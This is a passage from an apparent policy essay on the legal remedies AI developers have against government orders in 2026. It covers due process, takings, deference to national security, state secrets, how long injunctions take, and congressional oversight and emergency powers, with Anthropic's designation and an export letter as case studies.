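A compelled-speech claim does not depend on the government's motive, and it would apply to an order to retrain a model if courts accept that training is speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to let the government require approval before a model's release, even if the First Amendment applies, because the approval process would give developers procedural safeguards. By that reasoning, a company has a better case against a sudden private letter than against a licensing law passed by Congress.

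Due process normally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes something away. In an emergency, officials may act before hearing objections, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon could do so. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's petition, the majority treated procedural faults as harmless because hearing from the company earlier "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. This reasoning is troubling because an official who has already decided can always say that a hearing would have changed nothing.

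To claim due process, a company must also have an interest that the law protects. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to define what "entitlement" a developer has to build a model and when it begins. A signed contract to supply Claude is a much clearer entitlement than a plan to train its successor.

The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property under this rule, so a developer could argue that the government owes it compensation if officials copied its weights. The weights would be hard to price because nobody sells frontier weights on an open market.

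Two older cases show how compensation can depend on whether officials take possession. In the Kimball Laundry case, the Court decided in 1949 that the Army, which had taken over a laundry, owed the owners for the customers they lost as well as for the use of their plant. In 1958 it denied compensation to the owners of gold mines that the government had closed during the Second World War to free miners and equipment for other work. The government had never occupied or used the mines. If the Army ran a developer's data centre for a year, the developer's claim would resemble the laundry owners'. Anthropic's situation in June seemed closer to that of the mine owners, so it would probably have received nothing for its 18 days offline. Even full compensation would leave the government in control of what it had taken.

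### Deference and secret evidence

Judges know less than officials about foreign threats and fear that a mistaken ruling could lead to deaths. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's FASCSA designation in April, it said it would not "lightly override" the Pentagon on national security. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the court also found Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges" and would probably suffer some irreparable harm. A company with a serious case may therefore have to wait for months, even if the court agrees that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime.

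Courts have more reason to defer to an official who is judging a threat than to one who is interpreting a statute. An intelligence agency may well know whether a foreign army wants to use Fable, but it has no special knowledge of what "release" means in the export regulations.

The government can also withhold evidence under the state secrets privilege. In the leading case, United States v. Reynolds (1953), three civilian engineers died when a military aircraft crashed while testing secret equipment. Their widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. One victim's family obtained the report decades later. It described maintenance failures and contained little that looked secret.

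The state secrets privilege applies only if the head of a department formally claims it and a judge finds a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. If neither side can argue its case without the secret, the judge may dismiss the lawsuit. This would be a serious obstacle for a developer that claimed officials had made it train a model to favour the president, because its best proof would be the training instructions, which the government could call secret. Anthropic had an easier task in San Francisco because much of its evidence was public posts and unclassified emails.

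### How long relief takes

Because openly refusing an order risks prosecution, a company will usually obey under protest and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which normally lasts up to two weeks. The judge then decides whether to grant a preliminary injunction. The company must show that it will probably win the case, that it faces irreparable harm, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favour an injunction.

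The days in the table run from the government's announcement, its formal decision or its letter.

| Action | Start | First relief | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 1952 | 8 April | Day 21 (29 April): a district judge rules for the companies; an appeals court suspends his order the next day | Day 55 (2 June): the Supreme Court rules for the companies |
| Anthropic: social media orders and section 3252 designation | 27 February 2026 | Day 27 (26 March): preliminary injunction | Day 181 (27 August): the district court rules for Anthropic on nearly every claim |
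| Anthropic: FASCSA designation | 3 March 2026 | None; the D.C. Circuit refuses on day 36 (8 April) | Day 206 (25 September): the panel rules for the government; a rehearing request was pending on 20 November |
| Export letter | 12 June 2026 | Day 14 (26 June): Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos | Day 18 (30 June): Commerce lifts the controls; no court rules |

Anthropic caused some of the delay in its first case by waiting ten days after the announcement to sue. Judge Lin then put her injunction on hold for seven days so that the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). The company waited about five weeks for any protection. The steel companies went to court at once, but a judge refused them an emergency order the day after the seizure.

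In June, the only relief came from the department that had imposed the controls. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka observed that the order took effect immediately and left "[n]o litigation window."

### What a later ruling cannot undo

Officials could copy a model long before any of these rulings. If nothing limits how fast data can leave, two terabytes of weights could cross a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in less than half an hour. Reassigning chips is slower, because operators must stop some jobs and start others, but a cooperative cloud company could probably do it within a day.

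The steel companies waited 21 days for their first favourable ruling. In that time, the 30,000 chips in the earlier example could perform about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. A judge could then order the government to return the chips, but it could already have used them to train a model of that scale.

The judge could order officials to delete that model and any copied weights. It would be difficult to check that they had complied on a classified network, where a copy might survive in a backup or officials might have trained a smaller model on the original's outputs. No ruling could make officials forget what they had learned from the model about their opponents, or reverse a cyberattack they had carried out with it. Customers who had left the developer for a rival might not come back either.

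Money is easier to return, though it can take a long time. The unlawful tariffs had brought in over $130 billion. More than three months after the ruling, Customs had completed just over $20 billion in refunds and was processing tens of billions more, according to MLex's *US trade court orders Customs to update refund process for final entries* (2026). The government also argued that the trade court could not order it to reopen closed accounts for importers who had not sued, according to Thompson Hine's *DOJ Signals Intent to Appeal CIT's IEEPA Tariff Refund Injunction* (2026). A cloud customer who lost chips to an unlawful order would therefore take a risk by relying on someone else's lawsuit.

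### What Congress can do

A congressional committee can investigate without standing or a formal order. It can subpoena documents and witnesses, usually by a decision of its chair or a majority of its members. An official may refuse by claiming executive privilege, and the committee must then either ask the Justice Department to prosecute him or sue to enforce the subpoena. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021. Companies cannot claim executive privilege on their own behalf, so a developer's emails or a cloud company's usage logs may be quicker to obtain.

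Congress can also forbid the executive to spend money on a particular purpose. It could bar the Pentagon from paying to run any model whose weights it had obtained by compulsion. A president who vetoed the spending bill would lose the rest of the money in it, which gives Congress some leverage. The restriction would work better against a government cluster, which needs staff and electricity every day, than against an export letter, which costs almost nothing to send. Officials may also find money elsewhere. In the 1980s, after Congress cut off money for rebels in Nicaragua, White House staff funded them with profits from secret arms sales to Iran.

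It is harder for Congress to end an emergency than to refuse to fund one. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the two chambers end an emergency by a resolution that the president could not veto. In INS v. Chadha (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and sending it to the president. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, short of the two thirds required.

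If every member votes, a president can therefore keep an emergency in force with the support of 34 senators or 146 representatives. If emergency powers instead expired after 30 days unless Congress approved them, the president would need majorities in both chambers to keep them. This expiry rule would be consistent with Chadha, because Congress would be granting a power with a time limit instead of vetoing its use later.

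### Pending bills and the November elections

The Trade Review Act of 2025, a bipartisan bill, would have ended any new tariff after 60 days unless Congress approved it. The same rule could apply to a compulsory order to a single AI developer. The time limit in the DPA Modernization Act would not cover such an order. On military AI, The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. These reports would help inspectors but would not restrict what officials may ask a supplier to do.

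Rozenshtein wants Congress to set rules for autonomous weapons and surveillance. He thinks that if such rules had existed, Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military, and Hegseth would have had no reason to threaten it. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause supports this idea, since a statutory ban on either use would bind the Pentagon under every contract with that clause.

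When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, the Democratic majorities elected in November will choose the committee chairs, who can issue subpoenas, and will decide which bills reach a vote. A House majority can also block votes on ending a national emergency. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, but House Republicans had already changed the chamber's procedures to avoid a vote on the subject.

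Democrats will still need Republican help to pass a law. If they hold 56 Senate seats and 250 House seats, they need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills, and 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives to override a veto. They can investigate the president and decline to renew his expiring powers much more easily than they can take away permanent ones, such as those in the export law behind the June letter.

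The most urgent renewal, that of the DPA's main powers, may fall to the outgoing Congress because those powers lapse about three weeks before the new members take their seats. Democrats could bargain over AI in 2027 if Congress passes another short extension rather than renewing the powers for several years.

### When there is no order to challenge

In June, the government asked OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6. Nobody has reported a formal order behind the request. Sam Altman objected on X, writing, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to The Straits Times, but OpenAI complied. The company could have asked a court to rule in advance, but would have had to show a credible threat of punishment. Emil Michael's later remarks about using export controls on uncooperative developers would be good evidence of such a threat.

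A customer waiting for GPT-5.6 would have had a weaker case. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), social media users claimed that officials had pressed platforms into removing their posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing, largely because they could not show that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals. OpenAI could have said that it limited the launch for its own safety reasons. A company that officials pressed could make better use of the Court's ruling on informal coercion in the Vullo case, but it may not want to sue.

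A congressional committee can do more in such a case, because it could ask Altman and Lutnick under oath who made the request, what that person said would happen if the company refused, and which customers the government wanted. It would have to ask soon afterward, since the launch delay would end long before a bill passed. Both men might also have reasons to describe the conversation as friendly.

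### Acting first and answering later

Officials have a good argument for keeping judges out of the first hours of an AI emergency. A model that helps attackers break into hospitals can do great harm in a day, and officials who expect a lawsuit may wait for their lawyers before acting. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. They note that the United States created its aviation regulator in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon, and fear that reacting after a disaster could be too late with AI.

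But an order usually stays in force during a lawsuit unless a judge suspends it. All four actions in the table took effect before any court had considered them. The argument for speed therefore justifies letting the executive act first, but not the export law's near-total exemption from ordinary judicial review.

In an emergency, surveillance law already lets the attorney general authorise wiretapping for foreign intelligence without a warrant, but he must apply to a special court within seven days. Under the same rule, Commerce could have stopped Fable on 12 June, and Lutnick would have had to justify the order to a judge in writing by 19 June. The judge might still have sided with Commerce. Because the surveillance court usually hears only from the government, a court reviewing AI orders should also let a security-cleared lawyer argue for the company.
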